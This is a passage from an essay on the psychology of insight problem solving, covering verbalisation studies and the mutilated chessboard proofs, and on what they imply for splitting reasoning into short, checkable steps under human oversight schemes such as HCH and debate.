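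Of the 101 people analysed, 39 solved the puzzle. Eight of the 39 never got stuck, 11 followed the textbook order of searching, getting stuck and then finding the answer, and 20 went back and forth several times. Three of the eight who never got stuck still reported an "Aha!".

So about a fifth of the solvers had no visible impasse, and the true share may be higher. Fedor and colleagues excluded 26 people who solved the puzzle on their first attempt within about half a minute, because they might have known it already. If the puzzle was new to all 26, just over half of the solvers found the answer without getting stuck. The true share may also be lower, because someone can be stuck for a few seconds without making three repeated moves. Hans Stuyck and colleagues similarly argue that a full impasse accompanies insight less often than researchers used to think, though a subtler sense that something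 doesn't fit may still contribute. Shupe finds their argument compelling.

Fedor and colleagues also gave 67 of the people a button marked "I'm stuck". Among those who failed, 34 of 43 pressed it at least once, compared with 8 of 24 who succeeded. But people pressed it no more often when their moves showed they were stuck than when they were exploring. A coordinator who waits for helpers to say they need a new approach may therefore hear it at the wrong time. She could learn more from a record of their moves, because anyone can see when a person repeats herself. People who failed repeated about half their positions, while those who succeeded repeated about 30%.

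### What each account implies for dividing the work

If MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle are right, a group could solve the nine-dot problem without any member having an insight. The coordinator lists the 59,049 paths that start, turn and end on dots, and each helper draws some of them and counts the dots they cover. At ten seconds a path, this takes about 164 hours and proves that every such path fails, which a person working alone usually only suspects. If the group follows a rule to add a ring of positions whenever everything has failed, it then tries the 9.8 million longer paths. These take about 27,000 hours, roughly a tenth of the time available in Ought's larger imaginary tree.

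The rule about adding positions is the weak point, because somebody has to decide that positions are what the search lacks, and in other puzzles it lacks something else. Öllinger and colleagues describe a puzzle with three switches outside a house and one light bulb inside. The task is to find out which switch controls the bulb. You can use the switches as much as you like, but only until you open the door.

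A helper can quickly show that no pattern of switches is enough, because the bulb will be either on or off, and two outcomes aren't enough to distinguish three switches. From this argument, the coordinator can see that she needs a third outcome. She can ask somebody else what a person could notice about a light bulb apart from whether it is on, and "whether it is warm" is an easy answer. She then turns on the first switch for a few minutes, turns it off, turns on the second and goes in. The second switch controls the bulb if it is lit, the first if it is off but warm, and the third if it is off and cold. Here, explaining exactly why the first approach failed led to the question that produced the reframing, and the person who answered it didn't need to know about the switches.

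Most failures give less exact information about what is missing. A coordinator whose business plan has failed, for example, has no count of outcomes from which to work out what kind of thing she lacks. Batchelder and Alexander (2012), in *Insight Problem Solving*, contrast insight problems with puzzles that have a clear starting position, a clear goal and a list of moves. They think psychologists know very little about how people solve insight problems.

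Representational change theory is less favourable to dividing the work, but it doesn't rule it out. A coordinator could break up the chunks before anybody starts. Suppose she describes III = III + III as 13 sticks, gives one to each of 13 helpers, and tells them to try their stick in every position. The helper with the upright stick from the plus sign will eventually turn it on its side. He doesn't have to overcome his habits about plus signs, because his instructions never mention one. Asking McCaffrey's question, whether a part can be decomposed further, breaks up physical objects in the same way. Constraints are harder to deal with in advance, because somebody has to notice them first.

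The greater difficulty is that this theory relies on repeated failure to change what is active in one person's memory until she sees the problem differently. At least half of the Hamburg students needed more than five minutes for type C, and a serious problem might take months. A helper with a short turn would leave before her failures had any effect, and the next helper would start fresh. The next helper could read notes on which moves had failed, but reading about failures may not change how she sees the problem the way her own failures would. On the rival account, the notes should work nearly as well as her own failures, because "no line inside the square covers two new dots" is just as useful to someone who reads it as to the person who discovered it. Researchers could test this by giving some people a record of another solver's failed attempts and comparing them with people who had made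 the same attempts themselves.

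## Can people report the steps that led to a reframing?

A record of failed attempts helps the next person only if the first solver could write down what mattered about them. Overseeing reasoning one step at a time has the same requirement, because the overseer can judge only what she is told. Suppose she asks someone who has solved the candle problem how he thought of using the box as a shelf. He may not know what gave him the idea. He may know but struggle to say it, perhaps because he pictured the box against the wall and never put the picture into words. Someone else may never think of the shelf because he had to explain himself as he worked. These three difficulties would each need a different remedy.

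### Hints that solvers don't notice

In the two-string problem, a person must tie together two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. One solution is to tie a hammer to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier gave solvers a hint that looked like an accident. In most retellings, he brushed against a string and set it moving.

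*Thoughts Beyond Words* (Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks, 1993) summarises what Maier's solvers said afterwards. People who described building the solution step by step also mentioned the hint and how it had helped, but those who said the solution had come in a flash showed no sign of having noticed the hint.

Someone can therefore describe a solution honestly and correctly but leave out what led to it. The omission matters little if the overseer only wants to know whether the plan works, since anyone can see whether the swinging string comes within reach. It matters more if she wants to know why the solver chose this plan over others, as the village council did with its footbridge.

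Asking more pointed questions may not be enough to reveal what led to a reframing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews evidence that people sometimes don't notice something that influenced them, and sometimes notice it but don't realize that it influenced them. In the second case, a solver could sincerely say that he saw the string move but that it had nothing to do with his idea.

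Schooler and colleagues also describe a 1937 study in which Helen Durkin asked people to think aloud while working on a problem. They usually went quiet for a moment just before they suddenly reorganised the problem. A transcript would therefore have a gap at the point an overseer most wants to read. The gap doesn't show whether they were thinking without words or were just too absorbed to talk.

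People sometimes write down the crucial step without recognising it. In one of Schooler and colleagues' experiments, a few students wrote the correct solution to a puzzle about a pyramid in their notes without realising it was correct. This slightly supports dividing the work, because somebody else could have read the notes and tested the idea.

### Solving a problem while explaining it

Schooler and colleagues suspected that putting thoughts into words could make insight less likely. On their account, a reframing often depends on a fact that the solver knows but hasn't connected with the problem. In one riddle, a father dies in a car accident, his injured son is taken to hospital, and the doctor says, "This child is my son!" The doctor is the boy's mother. People know that doctors can be mothers, but they may not think of it. They can describe what they do with a fact once they think of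 it, but not how they recall it. If talking keeps their attention on what they can describe, they may be less likely to recall the missing fact.

To test this, the team gave 86 students six minutes to work on each of six insight problems, with a 90-second break after the first two minutes. During the break, one group wrote down how they had been trying to solve the problem, and the other did a crossword. The writing group solved 36% of the problems and the crossword group 46%. A second experiment with 123 students produced almost the same rates, 37% and 48%. A third group, which worked without a break, solved 51%, so the crossword hadn't given its group an advantage.

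The participants who had to write reports were already slightly behind before they wrote anything. Schooler and colleagues suggest that these participants worked differently because they knew they would have to report. The early gap was too small to establish this, but if Schooler and colleagues are right, an overseer could affect how someone searches for a solution just by saying that she will ask about it later.

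The next two experiments compared insight problems with analytic ones, which people can solve by working through the information they are given. Students in the talking groups said whatever crossed their minds, and an experimenter prompted them after 15 seconds of silence. In the first of these experiments, with 40 students, talking lowered success on the insight problems and made almost no difference on the analytic ones. The other experiment had 80 students in four groups, two of which repeated the comparison. There, talking lowered success by 35 percentage points on insight problems and by less than 2 on analytic ones.

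The remaining two groups first learned that people can get stuck in a mind-set and should then try another approach. This advice didn't improve their success on insight problems, and talking now lowered their success on analytic problems by 29 points. Schooler and colleagues think the students began treating every problem as if it might need an insight, and so relied on the kind of memory search that talking disrupts. Telling helpers to question their assumptions may therefore help little unless they also get a method for doing it, such as McCaffrey's two questions about parts and uses.

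The 35-point difference probably exaggerates the usual effect. For the last two experiments, the team used the three insight problems on which writing had done the most harm in the first two. They didn't choose the analytic problems that way, so the comparison favoured their theory. *The ineffability of insight* (Schooler and Melcher, 1995) also found harm only on insight problems, but the two studies share an author, so this isn't an independent replication.

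People who solved the problems while talking took about as long as those who solved them in silence. If talking had only slowed people down, the talkers should have taken longer. This suggests that extra time might not make up for the harm caused by talking, although nobody in these experiments got extra time.

### Insight or shapes?

In 2010, Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty proposed a different explanation in *Verbalization and problem solving*. At least two of the three insight problems in the last two experiments involved objects or shapes. In one of these problems, the solver turns a triangle of ten coins upside down by moving three of them. The analytic problems were mostly verbal. Someone picturing coins has to translate the picture into words before speaking, which could make the problem harder to solve whether or not it requires an insight.

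Gilhooly and colleagues therefore tested the two factors separately. They gave 80 students 32 problems, eight of each kind, and four minutes for each. Half the students worked in silence and half thought aloud, after practising on both insight and analytic problems. The table shows the average success rates, excluding problems that nearly everyone or almost no one solved.

| Kind of problem | Silent | Thinking aloud |
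|---|---|---|
| Verbal, insight | 65% | 64% |
| Spatial, insight | 49% | 42% |
| Verbal, analytic | 54% | 61% |
| Spatial, analytic | 41% | 35% |

Talking hurt performance more on spatial problems than on verbal ones, a statistically significant difference. The effect of talking did not differ significantly between insight and non-insight problems. Talkers did worse on 12 of the 16 spatial problems but on only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Gilhooly and colleagues say talkers did worse on 14 spatial problems, but their table shows 12.

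This study had twice as many people in each group and many more problems than the experiments it challenges, so it is better evidence. A general effect of 35 points would have been hard to miss, but the study doesn't rule out a small harm specific to insight. Averaged across the verbal and spatial problems, success on insight problems fell from 57% to 53% when people talked, while success on analytic problems stayed at about 48%.

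Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg had also found no harm from thinking aloud in 2004, when they gave people the candle problem after more thorough training in the method. According to Gilhooly and colleagues, that study compared 34 people who talked with 18 who worked in silence. A comparison that small could easily miss a difference of 20 points. Weisberg's later report of no harm, on three insight problems with 55 people in each group, is more convincing.

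Fleck and Weisberg thought that Schooler's students might have been explaining and justifying their attempts instead of just voicing their thoughts. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued that voicing thoughts you already have may slow you down but doesn't change how you think. They argued that giving reasons does change it, because you have to come up with thoughts that you wouldn't otherwise have had.

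A newer experiment found a much larger effect than Schooler's. In *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025) gave 120 students one problem each. Half saw a deer made of five lines, facing right, and had to move one line to make it face another direction. The other half had to replace letters with numbers to make a sum correct. The deer problem was solved by 57% of the students who worked silently and 13% of those who talked while working. On the sum, talking raised the success rate from 30% to 80%.

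These differences are very large and, with 30 people in each group, unlikely to be due to chance. But the experiment used only one problem of each type, and the insight problem was a picture. Gilhooly and colleagues would also expect talking to make rearranging a picture harder. The students had to explain their procedure too, and Ericsson and Simon expected that kind of talking to change people's thinking.

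The studies give good evidence that talking can make people worse at working with shapes, but only weak evidence that it hurts insight in particular. This is fairly encouraging for overseeing reasoning that is already in words. The effect of explaining is more worrying, because an overseer usually wants reasons, not just a stream of thoughts.

Having to give reasons might also affect the people who check steps. Schooler and colleagues describe an experiment by Timothy Wilson and Schooler in which people tasted and rated strawberry jams. The ratings of people who gave no reasons agreed quite well with those of experts. People who first wrote down reasons for their preferences agreed with the experts very little. Their ratings closely matched their reasons, but apparently because writing the reasons had changed the ratings. Jam is a matter of taste, so the effect may be much smaller when someone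 is checking a line of algebra.

### Whether insight needs working memory

Working memory is the limited store people use to hold and manipulate what they are thinking about. People can usually report its contents, so if insight depends on working memory, they might be able to report more of the process.

There is strong evidence that people with better working memory solve more insight problems. Vallée-Tourangeau and March (2020), in *Insight Out*, describe a study by Adam Chuderski and Jan Jastrzębski in which a large and varied group of people spent eight hours on insight problems, memory tests and other measures. Working memory capacity explained more than half of the variation in how well they solved the insight problems. The reframing itself could still happen outside working memory, because a good memory may help only by keeping more details of the problem available until one of them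 takes on a new meaning.

Dual-task experiments test the connection more directly by giving solvers a second task to do at the same time. Macchi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by two of them in which people given a demanding second task, such as a Sudoku, did worse on an insight problem than people given simple arithmetic. They conclude that the thinking behind insight is unconscious but still takes effort. On this view, giving a running commentary does harm because it uses effort that the search needs.

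An easy second task can have the opposite effect. Macchi and colleagues also report that Linden Ball and his team had people repeat a fixed series of numbers aloud, or listen to a monotonous voice reading digits, while they worked on spatial insight problems. Both groups did better than people who worked in silence. Ball's team thinks the numbers interrupted inner speech, which had been keeping people stuck on the wrong approach. This result is a problem for a method that depends on putting every step into words.

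Hans Stuyck and colleagues reported in 2022 that cognitive load, the amount people have to keep in mind, doesn't constrain the "Aha!" experience. All these findings could be true if keeping a problem in mind takes effort but the new view appears with little effort. The findings don't establish this explanation, because the experiments used different problems and second tasks. If this explanation is right, a solver could have full access to everything she was holding in mind and still be unable to report the change that solved the problem.

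### Watching what solvers do

An overseer may not need a report if she can watch the important steps. Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau, a psychologist at Kingston University, thinks laboratory puzzles have given a misleading picture of insight because people usually have to solve them in their heads. Vallée-Tourangeau and March call this second-order problem solving. In first-order problem solving, people work with the objects themselves, and each move changes what they see and suggests another move.

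One example is a bag containing 40 black socks and 50 brown ones. How many socks do you have to take out to be sure of getting a matching pair? People are tempted to use the numbers to calculate ratios, but someone who starts pulling out socks may soon notice that she always has a pair by the third sock. An observer could watch her draw every sock without seeing her realise that, with only two colours, any three socks must include a pair. A few draws suggest the rule, but the solver still has to put the argument into words.

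In *Insight with Hands and Things*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Steffensen and colleagues (2016) tested the idea with a puzzle about putting 17 animals into four pens so that every pen holds an odd number. Four odd numbers always add up to an even number, and 17 is odd, so the pens have to overlap. For example, three pens can hold five animals each and the fourth can hold three, if one animal stands where two pens overlap and is counted twice.

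In the first experiment, 24 students sketched on a tablet for ten minutes, and none solved the puzzle. Another group built models from pipe cleaners and small zebras. Six of the 23 builders solved it, and four others built overlapping pens that nearly worked. The team excluded three other builders who clipped their zebras to the pipe cleaners, which made the solution impossible. In the second experiment, the builders used metal hoops and toy cows, and 54% solved the puzzle, compared with 17% of those who used a tablet.

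It isn't clear that the builders did better because they handled the objects. People with a tablet could write numbers, and many spent the whole time trying to split 17 into four odd numbers. The builders had nothing to write with, which made this wrong approach harder to follow. Hoops also suggest overlapping circles to anyone who has seen the Olympic rings.

The recordings were useful even when people failed. Two of the students with a tablet drew something like overlapping pens and then went back to arithmetic. Three builders overlapped their pens but couldn't arrange the animals. A coordinator who knew what to look for could have told all five to continue, without asking them to explain their thinking. If she didn't know the solution, she might have thought the overlaps were unimportant, as they did.

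Ormerod and Ross describe an even less deliberate case. In the eight-coin problem, the solver must move two coins so that every coin touches exactly three others, which requires stacking some of the coins. One participant piled up some coins without thinking, as if tidying the table, and the pile suggested the solution. If an overseer had asked why the participant made that move, the participant would have had no relevant reason to give. Ormerod and Ross object that this approach doesn't explain how people get from an accidental arrangement to an understanding of it.

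### What the 2026 tests found

Newer experiments suggest that handling objects rarely raises success rates. In *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?*, Macchi, Inglese and Caravona (2026) asked 87 students to form four equilateral triangles from six pencils of equal length. The solution is a pyramid with a triangular base. It was found by 27% of those who worked on paper and 33% of those who had real pencils. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a comparison between groups of about 43 could fail to detect a modest benefit.

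In the second experiment, 59 students tried to correct I = II + II by moving one matchstick, without touching any. The success rate was 47% with an ordinary diagram and 79% with a photograph of real matchsticks, in which one stick of the plus sign clearly lay across the other. The photograph showed that the plus sign had parts, and people could use that information without handling the matchsticks.

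Macchi and colleagues also review a large study by Chuderski and his team, who compared how well people solved nine insight problems on paper and with real objects. Objects helped only with the eight-coin problem. Chuderski's team attributed earlier positive results partly to small samples and unusually poor performance on paper. In one such study, only 3% of people working on paper solved a problem about joining chains into a necklace, while 43% solved it in another study.

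In *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra*, Spiridonov, Erofeeva and colleagues (2026) ran three series of experiments on whether moving real matchsticks helps more with some kinds of difficulty than others. In their review, Macchi and colleagues report that success rates did not differ between moving matchsticks and looking at them, and that people who moved them more found it harder to drop broad assumptions about the equation.

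Handling objects is useful for oversight if it lets somebody follow the search without making success less likely, even if it doesn't help people solve the problem. Most of these results suggest that it meets this condition. In that respect it looks safer than making people explain themselves, which is why Macchi and colleagues recommend it to researchers.

However, most difficult problems don't have parts that people can move around a table. Watching a lawyer's hands, for example, wouldn't show how she reinterpreted a contract. Drafts, diagrams and discarded calculations can provide similar evidence, because people make them to solve the problem, not to satisfy an observer. But they leave out anything the solver never put on paper.

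Some steps towards a reframing are easy to put into words. Four triangles have 12 sides, so with only six pencils, each pencil has to be a side of two triangles. Almost all the science and engineering students in the pencil experiment worked this out within a few minutes, and several said it aloud. Anyone can check this reasoning, and it rules out every arrangement of separate triangles. But fewer than half of these students went on to build the pyramid. The others could state what the solution needed but didn't think of building in three dimensions.

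A coordinator could collect statements like this during natural pauses and otherwise let people work in silence. Once someone has a solution, asking for an argument can no longer prevent the insight, and other people can check the argument in short steps. The argument may be a reconstruction, though, like the accounts given by Maier's solvers who never mentioned the hint. If the coordinator demands a full commentary from the start, she may learn more about the search but make it less likely to succeed.

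## How much work does a reframing save?

If people can't report how they came to see a problem differently, a group could try searching every possibility instead. Trying every combination of dropped assumptions was feasible for a short list, but other searches grow much faster. The mutilated chessboard is a good test of how fast, because psychologists have studied how people solve it and mathematicians have proved minimum lengths for certain kinds of solution.

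### Thirty-one dominoes

Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from a 64-square chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all? The philosopher Max Black published this puzzle in 1946.

Most people start by laying dominoes. Someone who does well places 30 and finds that the last two squares aren't next to each other. She rearranges a few dominoes, tries again, and is left with a different pair of separated squares. She can't tell from these failures whether a better arrangement exists, and even fifty of them would be a poor reason to give up, because a complete chessboard has 12,988,816 different coverings.

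The short solution uses the colours. Opposite corners of a chessboard have the same colour, so if both missing corners are white, 32 black squares and 30 white ones remain. Neighbouring squares always differ in colour, so every domino covers one black square and one white. Placing 30 dominoes therefore always leaves two black squares. These can't be neighbours, so the last domino can't cover them and the covering is impossible.

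This solution replaces a question about arrangements with a question about two totals. Its reduction claim is that any board that dominoes can cover has equal numbers of black and white squares, which is true because each domino covers one of each. The converse is false. Removing both black neighbours of a white corner and two other white squares from a complete board leaves 30 squares of each colour, but no domino can cover the corner. Someone who assumed that equal totals guarantee a covering would count correctly and still get the wrong answer.

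### How people come to notice the colours

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) compared four versions of the board, each given to a different group. One had blank squares, one had ordinary colours, and the other two had words on alternate squares, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The experimenters offered hints to people who were stuck. The bread-and-butter group solved the puzzle about twice as fast as the blank-board group, and needed one hint on average instead of about three. The other two groups fell in between. Bread and butter are different things that belong together, which is also true of the two squares under a domino.

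Kaplan and Simon explain insight as two kinds of search. The solver first searches for an arrangement of dominoes. When that fails, she searches for another way to represent the problem, then uses the new representation to look for a solution. According to Chronicle and colleagues, theories based on search have generally failed to explain insight, but this one is an exception.

Nobody could search every possible representation, so Kaplan and Simon propose rules of thumb that narrow the choice. The most important is to notice invariants, features that stay the same across attempts. On this board, the two squares left over are always the same colour. *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* (Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich, 1995) describes Kaplan and Simon's finding that people who solved the puzzle quickly noticed the relevant invariants sooner, and more kinds of them.

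A coordinator could delegate the search for invariants. She could send a helper drawings of twenty failed attempts and ask what they have in common. The helper wouldn't need to know the history of the search. He could see the answer fairly easily on a coloured board, but on a blank one he would first have to think of colouring the squares.

Wolf and colleagues object that the theory of two searches fits any result, because a researcher can always explain an unexpected solution by adding another representation or rule of thumb. The theory also doesn't explain how people produce representations or decide to abandon one. This criticism is fair, and it matters to a coordinator, who can't assign somebody to "search the representations" without a method for doing it. Wolf and colleagues point out that the finding about invariants is useful whether or not the theory is right.

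Knowing a relevant subject also helps. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep*, found that chess players solved the mutilated checkerboard problem more often than other people did, and with a weaker "Aha!" experience, but did no better on the eight-coin problem. So a coordinator with many kinds of helper may get a reframing with little work from someone who finds it nearly obvious, if she can work out whom to ask.

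### Covering the board one column at a time

A group that doesn't notice the colours can still settle the puzzle by careful bookkeeping. The first worker lists every way dominoes could stick out of the left-hand column into the second. Each of the next workers receives one of these patterns, fills the rest of the second column in every possible way, and lists the patterns that stick out into the third. The coordinator removes duplicates and passes the patterns on.

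A pattern is a record of which squares in the next column already have a domino on them. With eight squares there are 256 conceivable patterns, but at most 56 of them can occur at any boundary between columns. The group therefore has to check at most 7 × 56 = 392 patterns, which takes about 98 hours at fifteen minutes each. In the last column, every pattern leaves a gap that dominoes can't fill. The group has then proved, without anyone having an insight, that the covering is impossible, and has used a small fraction of the 2,500 hours available in Ought's imaginary tree.

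Larger boards are much worse. The table assumes that somebody has again removed two opposite corners.

| Squares along each side | Patterns at each boundary, at most | Black and white squares |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 56 | 32 and 30 |
| 20 | 167,960 | 200 and 198 |
| 40 | About 131 billion | 800 and 798 |
| 100 | About 10²⁹ | 5,000 and 4,998 |

On a board with 20 squares a side, the work could take up to 800,000 hours, over three times what Ought's larger tree provides. With 40 squares a side, a single boundary could take 33 billion hours. The colouring proof doesn't get longer as the board grows, because only the two totals change.

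The workers could also keep the same columns and pass on much less information. The first column has seven squares. Dominoes that lie inside the column cover two squares each, so an odd number of dominoes must stick out into the second column. These cover an odd number of that column's eight squares and leave an odd number, so an odd number of dominoes must stick out into the third. The same happens at all seven boundaries between columns, and seven odd numbers have an odd sum, so the number of horizontal dominoes is odd. Going down the rows in the same way shows that the number of vertical dominoes is odd too. Two odd numbers add up to an even number, but the board needs 31 dominoes.

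The mathematician Shmuel Winograd found this proof, which splits well into short steps. Each worker is told "odd", does a sum that takes a few seconds, and says "odd" to the next worker. The saving comes entirely from what the coordinator asks them to record.

She might discover that without any sudden insight. On a six-by-six board, the slow method produces at most 15 patterns at each boundary. A helper reading the lists could notice that every pattern has an odd number of covered squares, and someone else could check whether this must be true on any board. Searching a small case completely and then looking for what the results have in common is probably the most promising way for a group to find such a reframing. It requires a small case that resembles the large one, which a business plan or a new theory may not have.

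### Proofs built from a single rule

A better-organised search might avoid this growth. For one very common kind of reasoning, mathematicians have proved that none can.

The logical version of the puzzle has a true-or-false variable for each pair of neighbouring squares, which is true if a domino covers that pair. The ordinary mutilated board has 108 such pairs. The rules are written as clauses, which are lists of statements where at least one must be true. For each square, one clause requires a domino to cover it, and other clauses forbid two dominoes from covering it. This makes 344 clauses, and the puzzle is whether they can all be true together.

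A resolution proof shows that they can't by using one rule over and over:

From (*A* or *x*) and (*B* or not *x*), conclude (*A* or *B*).

The rule is sound because *A* must be true if *x* is false, and *B* must be true if *x* is true. The proof is complete when it reaches an empty clause, which cannot be true.

A strip of three squares shows how the rule works. Let *a* mean that a domino covers the left and middle squares, and *b* that one covers the middle and right squares. The left square requires *a*, the right square requires *b*, and the middle square requires "not *a* or not *b*". Applying the rule to *a* and "not *a* or not *b*" gives "not *b*". Combining that with *b* leaves the empty clause, so dominoes can't cover the strip.

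This step is very easy to check because the checker sees two lines and a conclusion, and doesn't need to know anything about dominoes.

In 1964, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the mutilated chessboard as a hard test for programs that prove theorems. Stefan Dantchev and Søren Riis confirmed in 2001 that it is hard for resolution. For a board with 2*n* squares along each side, every resolution proof has at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, where *c* is a fixed positive number. Michael Alekhnovich independently proved a weaker bound, with the square root of *n* in place of *n* in the exponent.

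These results apply to every resolution proof, even one found by a lucky guess, so they bound the work of checking a proof as well as the work of finding one. Resolution can also imitate the column method, so that method is about as good as resolution allows, apart from the value of *c*. The bounds describe how the work grows with the board, but they give no useful figure for a board as small as 8 × 8, which a group can handle in 98 hours.

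Shortening an existing proof doesn't help much either. *How to discover short, shorter, and the shortest proofs of unsatisfiability* (2024) presents a method for shortening resolution proofs, and estimates that it could cut 30–60% from the proofs that leading programs produced for a set of competition problems. That is useful in practice, but a proof with 10²⁹ steps would still be far too long to read with half of them removed.

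Multiplication provides another example like the chessboard. Children learn that (*a* × *b*) × *c* equals *a* × (*b* × *c*), but SAT solvers, the programs that decide whether a set of clauses can all be true, do badly with multiplication. Most of them in effect search for resolution proofs, and for over a decade nobody knew whether they were missing short proofs or none existed. Liew (2026), in *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution*, proved that this law has no short resolution proof. For numbers with *n* binary digits, the shortest proof has a size of at least 2 to a power that grows like (*n* / log *n*)^¼.

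Liew gets this result by turning a problem about pairing things off into a problem about multiplication. The chessboard is also a pairing problem, since each domino pairs a black square with a white one. He also combines his argument with a recent result of Johan Håstad's to get an exponential bound for systems whose lines can be more complicated than clauses, up to a fixed depth of nesting. So letting workers write somewhat richer sentences isn't always enough.

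### What a new definition can save

Extended resolution adds one rule, which lets the person writing the proof introduce a new variable at any point as an abbreviation, such as "let *z* be true exactly when *x* and *y* are both true". This can't lead to a false conclusion, because the original clauses don't contain *z*. It can shorten proofs enormously. For example, the mutilated chessboard has extended resolution proofs whose length grows only polynomially with the size of the board.

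The column method shows why. On the board with 40 squares a side, a boundary can have about 131 billion patterns, but in every one the dominoes sticking out cover exactly one more square of one colour than of the other. A flowchart that reads the squares in order and keeps a running tally can describe all of these patterns with fewer than 1,000 boxes. If each box gets its own new variable, the proof can refer to all the patterns at once.

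*Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) describes a program that uses flowcharts of this kind, called binary decision diagrams. The program performed much better when it went through the board column by column, and nobody had to rewrite the puzzle in terms of colours first. This is good evidence that ordinary steps can produce a useful new description, although people chose the flowcharts and the order of the columns.

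Later proofs are shorter still. *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026) uses remainders after division by three. The black squares outnumber the white by two, and each domino covers one square of each colour, so the difference stays at two. Since two isn't a multiple of three, the remainder is enough to rule out a covering. The paper's method also lets a program prove a lemma once and reuse it elsewhere on the board. Reusing lemmas makes the proof for a board with 1,000 squares a side more than nine times smaller. For boards with at least 380 squares a side, the most compact proofs have fewer clauses than the statement of the puzzle.

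Another way to get a short proof is to allow addition. Each of the 32 black squares needs at least one domino, so adding up these requirements gives a total of at least 32. Each of the 30 white squares can have at most one, so adding up those limits gives a total of at most 30. Every domino appears once in each sum, so both sums count the same dominoes:

32 ≤ number of dominoes ≤ 30

A checker can confirm this without knowing anything about chessboards. The insight is in choosing which requirements to add and which limits to set against them.

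AI agents can now find changes of method like this for some families of problems. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had agents write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families. On average, each solver took an hour and a half to write and cost 37 dollars. Many of the solvers recover structure that was lost when people turned the problems into clauses. One detects problems about placing rooks on a board and counts the rows, which can't hold as many rooks as the rules require.

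This is impressive, since a general-purpose solver built from more than a hundred prototype specialists won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. It is weaker evidence that agents can discover a new reframing, because counting arguments like the one about rooks are well known and a model could have learned them in training. Green and colleagues say that agents are good at writing SAT solvers partly because there is a large public literature on them. Either way, a small verified program checks each proof, so nobody has to trust the agent.

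### An argument that machines reach more easily

In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), Marijn Heule, Benjamin Kiesl and Armin Biere found a short alternative to the colouring argument, which people tend to think of as *the* insight. They wanted an argument that a program could find more easily, because the colouring proof depends on an abstraction that doesn't appear in the clauses.

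Heule and colleagues exclude arrangements that the search doesn't need to consider. Two horizontal dominoes, one directly above the other, cover the same four squares as two upright dominoes would. So if the board has any covering, it also has one with no such horizontal pair, and the search can forbid those pairs from the start. The researchers rule out more patterns with similar replacements, until the few possibilities left quickly lead to a contradiction.

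Each replacement supports the claim that if the original puzzle has a solution, so does the puzzle with one more pattern forbidden. A checker who asks only whether the new rule follows from the old ones would reject the rule, because nothing in the original puzzle forbids two horizontal dominoes in a block. She has to see the replacement and confirm that it doesn't change the rest of the board. Heule and colleagues use a proof system called PR, in which each such step includes the replacement, so a program can check the step locally. Programs can also translate PR proofs into DRAT, a common format for SAT proofs, but *Apply All, Prove Once* notes that this makes them significantly longer.

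This is encouraging for a group of helpers. The question "Can you swap these two dominoes for two others that cover the same squares?" is about four squares, so a helper could answer it without seeing the board. A group that never thought of colours might still find a short proof by collecting such answers. Someone would have to think of asking about swaps, but that idea is useful in many other problems.

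### A proof too long for the universe

The most extreme gap between short steps and a short argument comes from the philosopher George Boolos, in *A Curious Inference* (1987). He starts with a function *f* that takes two whole numbers and obeys three rules:

*f*(*n*, 1) = 2

*f*(1, *x* + 1) = *f*(1, *x*) + 2

*f*(*n* + 1, *x* + 1) = *f*(*n*, *f*(*n* + 1, *x*))

In the first row of values, *f*(1, *x*) = 2*x*. The second row contains the powers of two. In the third, *f*(3, *x*) is a tower of *x* twos, each the exponent of the one below, so *f*(3, 4) is 2 to the power of 16, or 65,536. The fourth row grows so fast that *f*(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

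Boolos adds two more premises, that the number 1 has a property D and that whenever a number has D, so does the next number. He concludes that *f*(5, 5) has D.

Nobody doubts the conclusion, because the rules produce some whole number, and D passes from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and so on up to that number. Each step is trivial to check, but there are more steps than atoms in the universe, by a margin that no ordinary notation can express. Cleverer proofs in first-order logic, the standard logic for reasoning about individual objects, can skip most of these steps, but Boolos showed that the number of symbols they need is still at least the value of the tower of 65,536 twos.

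In second-order logic, which also allows statements about collections of objects, the proof takes about a page. We call a number reachable if it belongs to every collection that contains 1 and the number after each of its members. It isn't hard to show that *f* turns any two reachable numbers into a reachable number. Since 5 is reachable, so is *f*(5, 5). The numbers with property D form a collection of the kind used in the definition, so *f*(5, 5) has property D. The proof is shorter only because second-order logic lets us define "reachable" and reason about it.

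Boolos built this example to make the gap enormous, so it is little evidence of how large the gap is in everyday reasoning. But it does show that breaking an argument into steps of a fixed simple kind can make it unmanageable.

### Why a larger tree may not be enough

HCH has no limit on the number of copies, so a group in it could finish any of these finite proofs without a reframing, but a real group is limited. In Ought's tree, each extra layer multiplies the available work by about a hundred, so six layers would provide enough people to assign one to each pattern at a boundary of the board with 40 squares a side. For Boolos's inference, the number of people needed is a tower of twos, and the number of layers needed is a tower only about one two shorter, so even that many layers could not exist.

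Christiano proposes to reduce this work through distillation, which might do surprisingly well here. A model that had seen workers conclude that 10, 1,000 and 50,000 all have property D would probably learn to answer "yes" for any number. That answer would be right, and the model would have made the step that takes Boolos a page, but nobody would have written down why the step is valid. An overseer who asked for the reasoning in the original short steps would get the start of the list but never reach its end.

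Checking a sample of the steps can't safely replace checking them all. If a proof has 10²⁹ steps and one is wrong, a checker who reads a million at random has about one chance in 10²³ of seeing it. Debate's complexity result allows the checker to avoid reading the whole proof, but only if the opponent can find the mistake.

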